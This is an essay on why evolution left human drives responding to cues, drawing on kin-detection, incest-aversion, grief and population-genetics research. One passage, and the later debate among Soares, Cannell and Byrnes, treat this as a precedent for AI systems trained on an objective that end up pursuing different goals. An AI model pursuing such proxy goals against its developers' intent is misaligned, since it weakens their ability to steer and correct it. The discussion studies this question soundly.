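# Why natural selection did not redirect human drives towards abstract goals after intelligence evolved

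## What is puzzling about human drives after the rise of intelligence?

Natural selection is the process in which heritable traits become more or less common because of their effects on reproduction. It produced the human brain and its drives, which are evolved motivations, such as hunger or attachment to an infant, that make some states rewarding or aversive in themselves. Humans can also reason about distant consequences far better than other animals can, as when a farmer plans next year's harvest or parents plan a child's marriage. But people mostly use this ability to get what their drives already make rewarding, such as food, sex, status and the company of their children, and few treat those things as mere means to leaving more descendants. Selection continued while human ancestors were becoming more intelligent, so it is puzzling that it did not lead people to use their intelligence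 mainly to pursue reproductive success itself.

### Selection, fitness and the taste of fruit

Suppose a few primates carry a gene variant that makes ripe fruit taste sweeter to them. They eat more fruit, get through the lean months in better condition and on average raise more young, who inherit the variant. After enough generations, almost every animal carries it. The average matters because a single primate may have many young by luck, for example if lightning kills its rivals, and that is no evidence of how well its body or brain works. *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (Symons, 1990) makes this point using the philosopher Richard Burian's definition of selection as differential reproduction "in consequence of" design differences. A taste for sugar counts as an adaptation only if its advantage over other possible tastes helped to cause its spread.

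A variant can also spread by making its bearer help relatives, even if the bearer has fewer young as a result, because relatives probably carry some of the same variants. The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out the condition for this in 1964. *The inclusive fitness controversy*, by the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2017), gives it as rb − c > 0, where r is relatedness (one half for full sisters), b is the gain in the relative's reproduction and c is the loss in the helper's. If a forager gives up one child of her own and her sister raises three more as a result, the sum is ½ × 3 − 1 = ½, and a variant that inclines her to do this will spread. If her sister raises only one more, the sum is −½ and the variant will become rarer. The same reasoning extends to a Brazilian ant, *Forelius pusillus*, which Birch describes in a review of Samir Okasha's book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*. Some of its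 workers seal the nest from the outside each evening and die in the cold, which improves their sisters' chances of surviving.

Inclusive fitness is an individual's genetic contribution to later generations, through its own offspring and through its effect on relatives' offspring, weighted by relatedness.

A trait can spread because it raises inclusive fitness without the ant or primate that has it wanting to raise its fitness. The taste for sweetness spread because sugar supplies calories and calories helped primates to raise young, but the primate wants the fruit. Sweetness is a cue, a signal that the senses or the body can detect and that went along with fitness in the past. Eating sweet things is a proxy goal, something the animal wants for its own sake and that selection favoured because pursuing it usually raised fitness.

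*Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) describes the same gap in a simpler animal. Freshwater plankton move up and down in the water through the day, mainly in response to light intensity. The advantage of moving probably comes from something that varies with light, such as safety from predators. So one can describe the behaviour as having constant light as its goal and escape from predators as its function. An experimenter can separate the two with a lamp, roughly as saccharin separates sweetness from calories for humans.

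### Three ways to build a forager

A forager stands under a tree full of ripe figs. At least three quite different kinds of mind could lead her to eat them.

An animal might have a fixed response to a cue, such as swallowing when it tastes something sweet and spitting when it tastes something bitter. Fixed responses can be very well suited to their task. In *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, Cosmides and Tooby call machinery that is well designed to solve one set of problems "dedicated intelligence", and one of their examples of animal problem-solving is the male mouse. Male mice often kill unrelated pups, which brings the mother back into heat sooner, but they do not kill their own. A male's first ejaculation during mating starts a timer in his nervous system that counts off the days of a typical pregnancy, and he stops killing several days before any pups that could be his are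 due. The timer leads him to spare his offspring without any desire for them to live, though an observer might infer one.

Or she might have a drive served by flexible planning. The sweet taste is rewarding, and she can think about how to get more of it. She might remember the tree and come back when the figs ripen, lend a cousin a digging stick in return for a share, or stay away tonight because somebody saw a leopard. Cosmides and Tooby call this second ability "improvisational intelligence", which exploits temporary or novel local conditions. Her planning changes how she pursues the sweet taste but not the fact that she finds it rewarding, so if somebody offers her a sweetener with no calories, she will plan how to get that too.

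Finally, she might have an explicit reproductive goal. She would want many surviving descendants as an end in itself and choose her actions by reasoning about how they serve that end. She would eat the figs only because she believes that food keeps her alive and fertile. *Thou Art Godshatter*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes an agent of this sort, which he thinks is possible in principle. It would give up sweets as soon as they harmed its reproduction and would have sex only to conceive. Yudkowsky argues that it would eat without feeling hunger, so long as it knew that starving prevents reproduction, and would investigate without feeling curiosity, so long as it knew that aimless investigation often pays off.

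All three foragers eat the figs on an ordinary day, so their behavior then is poor evidence about which design an animal has. They behave differently when the cue stops predicting fitness, as with saccharin or contraception. The second forager can eat well while knowing little about nutrition, as long as sweetness remains a decent guide, whereas the third needs correct beliefs about every step from the fig to the grandchild.

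Humans look mostly like the second design, although plenty of people do want children and some want their family line to continue. Cosmides and Tooby, quoted in another of Yudkowsky's essays, describe organisms as "adaptation-executers, not fitness-maximizers". To move from the second design towards the third, a lineage would need some retargeting, a heritable change that makes a drive respond to an abstract concept instead of a cue.

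### How long intelligence and selection have overlapped

Brains in the genus *Homo* began to grow markedly about two million years ago. Early members of the genus had brains of roughly 600 to 700 cubic centimetres, and people today average around 1,350. The oldest fossils that many researchers assign to *Homo sapiens*, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 300,000 years old. Even counting only from then, natural selection has acted on large-brained, resourceful hominins for a very long time.

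It is hard to say when our ancestors could first think about their own descendants. Language leaves no fossils, so estimates of its origin vary widely. Some researchers put it within the last 100,000 years or so, when beads and other symbolic objects become common. Others believe that Neanderthals spoke too, which would push its origin back half a million years or more. The evidence for long-range planning is also inconclusive. Hominins were making stone handaxes about 1.7 million years ago, and it is hard to see how they did so without some picture of the finished tool. The wooden spears from Schöningen in Germany, which are between 200,000 and 300,000 years old, suggest organised hunting and preparation for it. But neither kind of tool shows that its maker ever reasoned about how many grandchildren a choice would bring. Selection could therefore have been acting on people able to think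 about their own descendants for anything from some tens of thousands of years to several hundred thousand.

### Dawkins's single instruction and Stanovich's leash

Richard Dawkins briefly raised a version of the puzzle in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). He argued that genes act too slowly to steer an animal from moment to moment. Instead, they influence in advance how the nervous system develops, and the nervous system then makes the decisions. As brains became more elaborate, they took over more of the policy decisions from the genes. Dawkins said the logical end of this trend would be for genes to give the brain a single overall instruction, to do whatever seems best for keeping the genes going. He said no species had reached that point.

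"Instruction" is a metaphor, since genes don't give orders. Birch's review of Okasha makes a similar point about talk of a gene "choosing" among variants, which is shorthand for one variant replacing others in a population. In literal terms, Dawkins's end point is a brain whose only built-in goal is to propagate its genes, with reasoning supplying everything else. That is close to the third forager. The trend looks as if it should lead to such a brain, and humans have gone further along it than any other animal, yet they still have the old list of rewards. In the same chapter, Dawkins gave examples of what such a list might contain: a sweet taste, orgasm, a mild temperature, a smiling child.

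Nearly thirty years later, the psychologist Keith Stanovich built on Dawkins's picture in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004). He uses Dawkins's terms "replicator" for the gene and "vehicle" for the organism that carries it, and argues that human vehicles can have interests of their own. He also borrows an image from the biologist E. O. Wilson, who claimed that genes keep culture on a leash. Susan Blackmore's review of the book explains how Stanovich uses the image. A bacterium is on a short leash because its genes may specify exactly what it does in given circumstances, while a long-lived animal in a changeable world needs a longer one. Blackmore compares the short leash to a driver sitting in her car and the long leash to a Mars explorer. Radio signals take too long to reach Mars for engineers on Earth to drive the explorer directly, so they give it some general goals and enough intelligence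 to carry out the mission.

In Stanovich's account a human being has both sorts of control at once. Some mental processes run on a short leash. In an interview for Beautiful Minds, *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, he describes them as autonomous, meaning that they run whenever their triggering stimulus appears, whatever the rest of the mind is doing. Others run on a long leash, and the reasoning that lets a person imagine an action without performing it, or criticise her own goals, belongs here. (About twenty years after the book he still stands by its main conclusions.)

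How free an animal is from fixed responses is a separate matter from how well its goals serve gene propagation. At the end point Dawkins imagines, the goal is very general and also exactly the right one for propagating genes. A Mars explorer with general goals and a good deal of freedom may pursue something else entirely, and Blackmore reports Stanovich's view that people are sometimes like an explorer "run amok". So an increase in intelligence, even one that loosens the control of fixed responses, does not guarantee that the animal's goals will move closer to fitness, and some further cause would be needed to move them.

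### What a more abstract drive might have aimed at

"Abstract goal" can mean several things here, and it is easy to slide between them.

The most demanding candidate is inclusive fitness in Hamilton's technical sense, a concept nobody had before the twentieth century. To calculate hers, the forager would start with the number of adult offspring she actually produces and adjust it to what it would have been without her neighbours' help and harm. Then she would add the effects of her own behaviour on each neighbour's reproduction, multiplied by that neighbour's relatedness to her. Birch points out that this makes sense only if reproductive success is a sum of separate parts, each due to a single actor. Suppose two foragers together drive off a predator that neither could have managed alone, and five children survive as a result. There is no obvious way to divide the credit. Birch thinks the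 assumption is approximately true when selection is weak, which is enough for much of biology. Yudkowsky notes that relatedness depends on shared variation within the population, so the DNA that people have in common with chimpanzees does not make chimpanzees close kin.

Wanting many surviving grandchildren is a far simpler goal than wanting inclusive fitness. It leaves out nieces and cousins and is only a rough substitute for inclusive fitness, but a forager with language and a little arithmetic could have understood it. The fact that nobody had the concept of inclusive fitness largely explains why people do not crave it, but does much less to explain why they do not crave grandchildren above everything else.

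Humans also lack drives towards middle-level concepts such as nutrition. A drive towards nourishment as the forager understands it, instead of towards sweetness and fattiness, would still be far from an explicit reproductive goal, but it would be a step in that direction, and it would have made saccharin unappealing to anyone who knew what it was. Feedback on nutrition is also much faster, since people can notice within days or weeks that a food leaves them weak, whereas the number of their surviving grandchildren takes decades to settle. Slow feedback might therefore explain why people lack a desire for grandchildren without explaining why they lack a desire for nutrition.

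People who debate AI raise this question because human evolution is the precedent they have for a powerful optimising process producing a general intelligence. Selection worked on a single criterion, but it produced creatures that want many other things. Developers also train AI systems by repeatedly adjusting them against a measured objective, so some researchers expect a similar gap between what the training rewards and what the system ends up pursuing. How far the precedent applies to AI depends on why the gap arose in humans. If people have proxy goals because their drives evolved before they could represent the real objective, the order may matter a good deal, since language models learn many concepts from text before developers train them towards particular goals.

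Several explanations have been proposed, and they can be combined. One is that the ability to think about descendants may be so recent that selection has had few generations to act on it. Another is that a more abstract goal would have brought no reproductive advantage, because the old cues worked well enough or because reasoning from mistaken beliefs would have done worse. A third is that the genome may have no easy way to attach a drive to an idea that each person has to learn after birth. Yudkowsky stresses that drives were in place long before planning, which evolved to serve them. A related explanation is developmental lock-in, in which a trait resists change because later-developing parts of the organism depend on it. Finally, some people suspect that the change required conditions that were missing until recently, and that contraception may now have created them by separating sex from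 reproduction.

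## How far do human drives still respond to cues?

The puzzle rests on the assumption that human drives still respond to cues and not to an understanding of fitness. Saccharin is the usual example, but it is a weak one because using a sweetener has almost no effect on reproduction. A harder test needs a drive that matters a good deal to fitness, and people whose own beliefs contradict the cue. Feelings towards brothers and sisters come close to meeting these conditions.

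### Telling who is a sibling

According to Hamilton's reasoning, selection can favour helping a sibling where it would not favour giving the same help to a stranger. Sex with a sibling tends to produce less healthy children, because they are more likely to inherit the same harmful gene variant from both parents. Nobody can see relatedness directly, so selection could favour a willingness to help siblings and an aversion to sex with them only if the brain had some other way of telling who was a sibling.

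Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, proposed that people use two cues to estimate how closely they are related to a possible sibling. An older child can see her mother caring for a newborn, who in the ancestral environment was almost certainly her sibling. A younger child had not been born when the older one was a newborn, so he relies on the number of years they live together while growing up. Lieberman and colleagues argue that these cues have to be built in, because a child could not learn which signals go with relatedness without already knowing who its relatives were.

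They tested the idea on more than 600 people, mostly students. One group of 154, covering 287 sibling pairs, reported how many favours they had done for each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney to that sibling. Others said how disgusting they would find sexual contact with a sibling, or ranked nineteen offences by moral wrongness, including consensual sex between a brother and sister. The table shows the correlation between years of living together and each measure, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

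| Measure | Had not seen mother care for the newborn sibling | Had seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism towards the sibling | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Moral opposition to sibling incest | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| Disgust at sexual contact (ranked) | 0.33 | −0.10 |
| Disgust at sexual contact (rated, men only) | 0.24 | −0.18 |

The number of years siblings had lived together mattered only for people who lacked the better cue. People who had that cue reported high altruism however long they had shared a home, while the others reached the same level only after between 14 and 18 years of living together. Sexual disgust follows the same pattern as helping, although the two have little else in common. Years with a same-sex sibling were unrelated to moral opposition to incest, and years with a sibling did not predict generosity towards other people. A stable, traditional family might make children both generous and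 strict about sex, but that would not explain these two results.

Beliefs are hard to separate from cues because they usually agree. People know which of their siblings are full, half, step or adoptive, and they have generally lived longest with the full ones. Lieberman and colleagues separated the two statistically among participants with older siblings. Years together predicted all three measures of aversion even with belief held constant, but belief predicted none of them once years together were held constant. With the same controls, altruism correlated more strongly with belief (0.29) than with years together (0.12), and the latter correlation narrowly missed statistical significance.

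They then looked at participants who knew that an older sibling was a step or adoptive one. These people all held the same belief, so belief cannot explain the differences among them. More years of living together still went with more altruism (a correlation of 0.38 across 22 pairs) and, among men, with more disgust (0.47 across 16 pairs). Lieberman and colleagues conclude that cues prevail when they conflict with beliefs. The samples are small for that conclusion, and the comparison does not quite test it, because cues could still affect people who know better even if that knowledge also makes a difference.

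The basic pattern has held up well in surveys. Sznycer, De Smet and colleagues (2016), in *Coresidence Duration and Cues of Maternal Investment Regulate Sibling Altruism Across Cultures*, tested it in six samples from California, Hawaii, Belgium, Argentina and a village of about 600 people on the Caribbean island of Dominica. (One of the two Californian samples seems to be largely the original one, since the average ages match to two decimal places.) When the mother cue was absent, more years together were associated with more altruism in all six samples, though only weakly in Argentina. When the cue was present, there was no such association in any sample. Stated relatedness again had a separate effect on altruism.

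The same surveys may offer a better test of whether people respond to cues or to their beliefs about relatedness. Half-siblings have a relatedness of one quarter whether they share a mother or a father, so a person who helped siblings according to known relatedness would treat the two kinds alike. But participants in California, Hawaii and Belgium were about as altruistic towards a younger half-sibling on the mother's side as towards a full sibling, and no more altruistic towards one on the father's side than towards a younger step-sibling. The mother cue explains this pattern well, though the groups were small and a father's other children often grow up in a different house.

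The evidence so far rests on what people say about their feelings, and evidence on behaviour is less clear. Babchishin, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Characteristics and risk factors for sibling incest*, surveyed 1,863 adults, of whom 13% reported some sexual contact with a sibling, most often as childhood curiosity or games. Close contact in childhood went with slightly lower odds of sexual contact, but the link disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors, including disgust and sexual interest in the sibling. Closeness is supposed to work through that disgust and lack of interest, so the lost link is only weak evidence against the theory. Seeing one's mother with the newborn made no difference, which is harder to reconcile with the theory.

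### Unrelated children who grow up together

In 1891 the Finnish scholar Edward Westermarck suggested that people who live closely together from early childhood develop a sexual aversion to each other. Researchers have since tested his idea in two social arrangements where people raised together knew they were not related.

Until the early 1980s, most Israeli kibbutzim, which are collective settlements, raised children of the same age together in a communal house where they ate, studied, bathed and slept. The sociologist Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 marriages among people who had grown up this way and found only 14 between members of the same peer group. He reported that none of those 14 couples had spent their first six years together without a break. He also studied all 65 members of the second generation in one kibbutz and found no sexual relationships within a peer group, according to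 the abstract of his 1971 paper in the PsychTable database.

For decades the kibbutz was the leading example used to support the Westermarck hypothesis. *The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim* (Shor, 2015) describes how later work has weakened that evidence. John Hartung reanalysed the figures and found that the number of marriages within peer groups was close to what would be expected given how many other partners were available. Shor and Simchai interviewed 60 people who had grown up in the communal system. More than half remembered moderate or strong attraction to at least one peer, and hardly any remembered aversion. Many said they had avoided romance for fear of damaging the group. Lieberman and Lobel surveyed 49 others and reported that the hypothesis held, but Shor reads their results as showing that men found female peers less attractive the longer they had lived with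 them, while women found male peers more attractive.

Shor also notes that kibbutz members felt far more strongly about sex between siblings than about sex between peers, even though they had spent more time with the peers. Shor takes this as evidence against the idea that closeness alone produces the aversion. The difference fits a social rule about siblings quite well, but it may also fit the mother cue, which older siblings could have had and peers could not, so the kibbutz evidence isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

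Minor marriage in Taiwan is a better test. A family would adopt a small girl, bring her up alongside its own son and marry the two when they were old enough. Everybody knew they were not blood relatives, and the parents wanted grandchildren. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf studied household registers from the period of Japanese rule and found that these couples had roughly a quarter to a third fewer children than couples who met as adults, and divorced more often. The effect was largest when the girl had arrived in her first few years. Poverty or the harsh treatment of adopted daughters might explain part of the overall effect, but poverty does not obviously explain why it varied with the girl's age at adoption.

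How early the exposure has to come is still a matter of argument. Lieberman and colleagues found that the total number of years together usually predicted people's feelings better than the age at which they began. Luo (2011), in *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?*, found signs of a sensitive period, because among men without the mother cue, those less than about three years apart in age from a sister showed the stronger aversion. For the present question it makes little difference who is right. The Taiwanese couples had correct beliefs about their relatedness and a family that pressed them to reproduce, and a cue from childhood still lowered the number of children they had. (It did not stop them, of course. Most had several.)

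### Grief and family size

If a drive depends on cues that went along with fitness in the past, its strength might match past conditions better than present ones. In 1989, Charles Crawford, Brenda Salter and Kerry Jang looked for this pattern in parents' grief. They used reproductive value, which is roughly the number of future children an individual of a given age can expect. Suppose half of all newborns die before fifteen and the survivors have four children each on average. Reproductive value is then two at birth and four at fifteen, after which it falls as the childbearing years pass.

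Crawford and colleagues asked 221 Canadian adults to imagine the deaths of children of different ages and judge which would cause a parent the greater sense of loss. Imagined grief rose with the child's age until around adolescence and then declined. It had a correlation of 0.64 with reproductive value in Canada and 0.92 with reproductive value among the !Kung, a hunter-gatherer people of southern Africa. Reproductive value in the two populations differs mainly in childhood. Few Canadian children die, so a Canadian ten-year-old has barely more reproductive value than a newborn, whereas among the !Kung the difference is large. The Canadians' imagined grief therefore seems to fit the death rates of foragers better than those of their own country.

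This is a lovely result, but it deserves less weight than people often give it. The 0.92 correlation was calculated from ten averages, one for each age group, rather than from 221 people's individual answers. Any two smooth curves that rise and then fall at about the same age will correlate highly, whatever produces them. Grief might follow such a curve because a parent's attachment grows over the years and then loosens as the child becomes independent. The participants were judging other people's imaginary grief, so their answers may reflect common opinion about grief more than grief itself. Reproductive value also leaves out the years of care that a young child still needs, which any fitness-based account of parental feeling would have to include.

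The Tsimane farm, hunt and fish in lowland Bolivia, and Tsimane women have about nine births on average. Lisa McAllister and colleagues (2012) asked women how many children they would ideally have, and found that they tended to have more than that. So desire for sex, attachment to babies once they arrive and the wishes of husbands can keep birth rates very high even when women aren't aiming for so many children, at least where contraception is scarce.

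The exact gap is unreliable. A mother who names an ideal number may be thinking of living children rather than births, and some Tsimane children die young. She may also be reluctant to name a number smaller than the family she already has, in which case the true gap is larger than the reported one. And a woman who wanted as many surviving descendants as possible might sensibly prefer six well-fed children to nine hungry ones. But the Tsimane figures do show that we can't infer a strong wish for a large family from the fact that a woman has one.

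### Emotions that follow from beliefs

Human drives respond to more than sensations. A man who reads in a telegram that his son has died abroad is grief-stricken at once, although the piece of paper doesn't resemble a death and nothing like it existed in the ancestral environment. Similarly, a rumour of an affair can make someone jealous even if she has seen and heard nothing for herself.

Fathers' behaviour is the hardest for a simple cue theory to explain. Sznycer and colleagues cite several studies in which men invested less in a child when they doubted that it was theirs. These doubts may begin with a cue, such as the child's face, but they can also come from a neighbour's remark or from counting months on a calendar. Paternity can't be seen, and it is about as close to a fact about fitness as anything in ordinary life. When a man changes his behaviour because of what he has concluded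 about paternity, a very old drive is responding to an abstract belief.

These are exceptions to the idea that drives respond only to the senses, but they fall short of an explicit reproductive goal. In each, the belief is about a particular person to whom the believer is already attached. The telegram devastates the father because it is about his son, to whom he became attached over years of feeding and carrying him. *Health and Functioning in Grandparents After a Young Grandchild's Death* reports that grandparents who had helped to look after the child felt more despair than those who had rarely or never done so, although all of them knew that they had lost a grandchild. Segal and Bouchard (1993), in *Grief Intensity Following the Loss of a Twin and Other Relatives*, found that surviving identical twins reported more grief than surviving fraternal twins, as a theory of grief based on relatedness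 predicts. But identical twins also tend to be closer in life, so the finding does not show whether the survivors were responding to relatedness or to closeness.

Some parts of grief respond little to belief. *An evolutionary account of vigilance in grief* lists watchfulness for signs that the dead person is nearby as a common symptom of grief. A widow who arranged her husband's funeral may still look up when she hears a key in the door. Her belief that he is dead was enough to start her grief, but it does not stop her listening for him.

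Doubts about paternity are harder to explain by cues alone, since the man has had every cue of daily life with the child, yet believing that it may not be his seems to weaken his attachment. Part of that may be anger at the mother. Adoptive fathers commonly love their children very much, though they know from the start that the children are not genetically theirs, which suggests that the drive does not require a belief in descent. Such beliefs may still affect the feeling itself.

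Some people explicitly want descendants. In Genesis, God tells people to be fruitful and multiply, and aristocratic families have schemed for centuries over heirs and bloodlines. *Do Social Timing and Gender Matter to Parental Depression*, a study of bereaved parents in China, reports that losing a child in young adulthood affected parents more severely than losing one later, and attributes this to worry about continuing the lineage. These goals are abstract, and people have made great sacrifices for them, but they still differ from inclusive fitness. For example, a family that counts only descendants through sons disregards its daughters' children, who carry just as large a share of its genes.

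### Counting people and asking what they want

Much of the debate over how to describe human drives has taken place among people who disagree about AI. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, the AI researcher Nate Soares (So8res, 2022) argues that humans clearly do not pursue fitness. He asks readers to consider two offers. The first would replace their enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that serves the same useful function better, by calculation. The second would kill them now and use their atoms to build something that promotes their genes as effectively as those atoms can. For an agent that cared only about fitness, the second would be close to the best offer imaginable, but most people find it horrible. Soares grants that people care about having children and love the ones they have, but he denies that this makes fitness their aim.

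One of his questions is less convincing. He asks whether you would stop loving your children if they moved to silicon and no longer had genomes, and expects the answer no. A commenter on the post, TurnTrout, objected that the history of selection does not settle whether its "objective" concerns DNA in particular or any copy of the same information. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* similarly argues that selection favours heritable traits in any medium, and that most people want a future with many people like themselves, so human goals at least partly match what selection favours. But a wish for humanity to continue is a poor match for fitness, which depends on how one variant does against its rivals in the same population, because a future full of people in general favours no variant over the others.

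Jacob Cannell, in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), thinks Soares is looking at the wrong thing. Cannell measures evolutionary success by the number of copies of the genes, and by that measure humans are very successful, scoring more than 10,000 to a typical great ape species' 1. He argues that if intelligence had broken the link between drives and reproduction, we might expect to find the ruins of intelligent species that lost interest in breeding, and there are none. He also disputes that human motives are so far from fitness. He says some people consciously aim at something like it, and offers the nobility's talk of bloodlines as evidence of a deeper drive to procreate.

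Others replied under the post that selection does not work towards large numbers. TekhneMakre gave the example of a gene whose carriers reproduce slightly more than everyone else, but each copy slightly lowers the whole species' reproduction. If carriers always have 10% more young than non-carriers, but the average falls from 2.2 young per animal to 1.8 as the gene spreads, the gene will still take over and the species will shrink. So eight billion people are not in themselves evidence that selection has produced what it selects for. Cannell answered that selection also acts between groups and species, and that on any reasonable measure humans have not failed. His second point is hard to dispute, but it only covers how things have turned out so far.

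Steven Byrnes, another AI researcher, debated human motives with Cannell. Cannell had offered the example of an ancient Sumerian who lived for the success of his children and kin, and Byrnes was willing to suppose that this motive was as close to fitness as one could reasonably hope for. But he doubted that wanting something close to fitness reliably produces fitness. The two may coincide for thousands of years and then diverge once people have the technology to change their circumstances radically, for instance by copying their minds into computers and doing without DNA. Cannell said that this was speculation, not evidence, since it has not happened. Byrnes also pointed out that people could pursue fitness much more closely than they do. For example, men could be paying their life savings to donate sperm.

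Cannell and Soares are largely answering different questions. A bacterium can have trillions of descendants without having any motives, and a couple who long for a large family can be infertile. The size of the human population is therefore poor evidence about what people want, and people's refusal of Soares's offers is poor evidence about how well their genes have done. The puzzle about drives concerns what people want, so Cannell's better point is the one about motives, because the Sumerian and the duke with his bloodline did exist and a premise that denied this would be false.

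Human drives still attach mostly to particular people, things and experiences, and cues do much to determine which ones and how strongly. Beliefs can arouse, direct and sometimes weaken a drive, usually because they concern something the person already cares about. Some people also want descendants for their own sake. But very few have maximizing their number of surviving descendants, let alone their inclusive fitness, as an ultimate goal for which they would give up any other pleasure or attachment.

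## Were there enough generations to change what humans want?

The simplest explanation is that selection had too little time, but whether that is right depends on the change in question. People may have been able to think about their own descendants for only some tens of thousands of years. Rough estimates from population genetics indicate that selection can do quite a lot in that time, but giving people a new goal is a much bigger change than making them fonder of babies.

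### Counting the generations

Selection acts over generations, and 300,000 years contain roughly 11,000 of them at about 27 years each. The generation length comes from *Human generation times across the past 250,000 years* (Wang, Al-Saffar and colleagues, 2023), which estimated it from DNA. Older parents pass on a slightly different mix of new mutations from younger ones. Wang and colleagues measured this difference in 1,247 Icelandic families, then examined the mix among 25 million mutations that arose at different times in the past. The estimated average was 26.9 years per generation, with fathers averaging 30.7 years and mothers 23.2.

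*Limited role of generation time changes in driving the evolution of the mutation spectrum in humans* challenges this method. It argues that parents' ages explain only a small part of the changing mix of mutations, so something else may have distorted the estimates. Wang and colleagues also found generations of only 20 or 21 years among the ancestors of today's Europeans and Asians, which would raise the total to about 15,000 generations. An error of that size hardly matters here, because the strength of selection is uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

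### How long one gene variant takes to spread

The selection coefficient, s, is the proportional reproductive advantage of a new gene variant over the old one. If s is 0.01, carriers of the new variant leave 101 offspring for every 100 that other people leave. The ratio of new copies to old copies is therefore multiplied by 1 + s each generation.

A new variant begins as one copy among 2N, because each of the N people in the population has two copies of the gene. To take over, it has to go from odds of about 1 to 2N against it to odds of about 2N to 1 in its favour. Growth at rate s takes about ln(2N)/s generations to bring the odds level, and the second half of the journey takes as long as the first:

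generations to spread ≈ 2 ln(2N) / s

Geneticists often use an effective population size (N) of 10,000 for ancestral humans. This is the size of an idealised population in which gene frequencies would drift by chance as much as they did in the real one, and it is smaller than the number of people who were alive. At that size, a variant with an advantage of 1% takes about 2,000 generations to spread, or a little over 50,000 years. One with an advantage of 0.1% takes about 20,000 generations, or more than half a million years. Population size makes little difference because the time depends on its logarithm. An N of a million raises the first figure only from 2,000 generations to 2,900.

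The same formula gives the smallest advantage that would have taken a brand-new variant all the way through the population in a given time.

| Time available | Generations | Smallest sufficient advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 years | 1,900 | 1.1% |
| 100,000 years | 3,700 | 0.5% |
| 300,000 years | 11,000 | 0.2% |
| 500,000 years | 18,500 | 0.1% |

These are small advantages. At 0.2%, carriers raise 501 children for every 500 that other people raise.

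However, most new favourable variants are lost by chance. The first carrier may die young, or her children may all happen to inherit her other copy of the gene. *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* puts the chance of losing a slightly favourable variant in the very first generation at about 37%. The chance that the variant is never lost this way is roughly 2s, where s is its reproductive advantage, so about 98 out of 100 new variants with a 1% advantage disappear. The rule dates back to the biologist J. B. S. Haldane in the 1920s. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* confirms it by simulation, with 200,000 trials for each value of s, though the rule fails when s is large. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* explains the general version, which divides 2s by the variance in the number of offspring, so the odds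 are worse if some people have far more children than others.

The wait for a useful mutation can be longer than the time it then takes to spread, depending on how many different mutations would have the same effect. In his 2007 essay *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, Yudkowsky assumes one copying error per 100 million DNA letters per generation. At that rate, a particular change to a single letter would appear about once every 5,000 generations in a population of 10,000. If it gave a 1% advantage, it would have to appear about fifty times before one copy was likely to survive, which would take 250,000 generations. But if any of a thousand different changes had the same effect, the wait would fall to 250 generations.

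### Changing a trait without new mutations

Selection often has no need to wait, because people already differ in how strongly they feel most drives, and many genes contribute to the differences. Animal breeders have a simple formula for what happens when selection acts on variation of this kind:

R = h²S

S, the selection differential, is the difference between a trait's average in the whole population and its average among parents, counting each parent once per child. Heritability, h², is the share of the trait's variation that parents reliably pass on through their genes. R is the resulting change in the trait's average in the next generation.

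Suppose that people who are more attached to infants raise slightly more children, so that the average parent is 0.1 standard deviations above the population average in attachment. If heritability is 0.2, each generation will be 0.02 standard deviations more attached than the last. After 50 generations, or about 1,350 years, the average will have risen by one standard deviation. A person of average attachment would then be more attached than about 84% of the original population.

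If this continued for 11,000 generations, the average would move by 220 standard deviations, which is absurd. Selection on a drive usually weakens or reverses once the drive reaches a level that works well. For example, a parent too reluctant to put a baby down will not gather much food. The genetic variation can also run low. Still, even if S were a hundred times smaller, a shift of one standard deviation would take 5,000 generations, less than half the time that *Homo sapiens* has existed.

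### What selection has done in the last 10,000 years

Lactase persistence is the standard example of fast human evolution. Most mammals stop making much of the enzyme lactase after weaning, so they can no longer digest lactose, the sugar in milk. Most adults in northern Europe keep making it, mainly because of a change to one DNA letter near the lactase gene. The variant was rare among Europe's first farmers and became common only within the last 5,000 years or so, fewer than 200 generations. Herding peoples in East Africa and Arabia have different mutations in the same stretch of DNA with much the same effect, so more than one mutation could produce the trait.

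Published estimates of the variant's advantage range from about 1% to well over 10%. An advantage of 4% would take a variant from 1% of gene copies to 50% in about 115 generations. But the mutation only had to keep an existing gene switched on past the age at which it normally shuts down, rather than create an enzyme.

Ancient DNA now shows how common such changes were. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, studied the genomes of 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years, along with 6,438 modern people. Gene frequencies also change when populations move and mix, so the researchers asked whether the date at which somebody lived helped to predict a variant's frequency once they had allowed for ancestry. They found 479 regions of the genome where the probability of selection in a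 consistent direction was above 99%, and the lactase region was one of them. Outside a cluster of immune genes, the median selection coefficient was 0.86% and the highest was 4.3%. An advantage of 1%, the more generous of the two figures used above, is therefore quite ordinary for variants that selection has visibly favoured. (The study could easily miss weaker ones, so the true typical value is lower.)

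The variants with the clearest evidence of selection tended to affect blood, immunity and inflammation. Akbari and colleagues found no similar concentration in genes linked to psychiatric traits. But they did find changes related to the mind when they used polygenic scores, which add up many variants with small effects, each weighted by its estimated effect on a trait in people today. Over ten thousand years, the average score for schizophrenia fell by about 0.7 standard deviations, the score for performance on intelligence tests rose by about 0.7, and the score for body fat fell by 1.0. The schizophrenia trend disappeared only after they left out 825 regions of the genome.

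It is hard to say what these trends meant at the time, because the scores come from industrial societies. The score for household income rose, for example, but Bronze Age farmers were not selected for household income. The trends still give a realistic speed for change in a trait that depends on many genes. One standard deviation in 10,000 years is about 0.003 standard deviations per generation, roughly a seventh of the rate in the example about attachment to infants. At that rate, 50,000 years would be enough for a very large change, provided that selection continued in the same direction.

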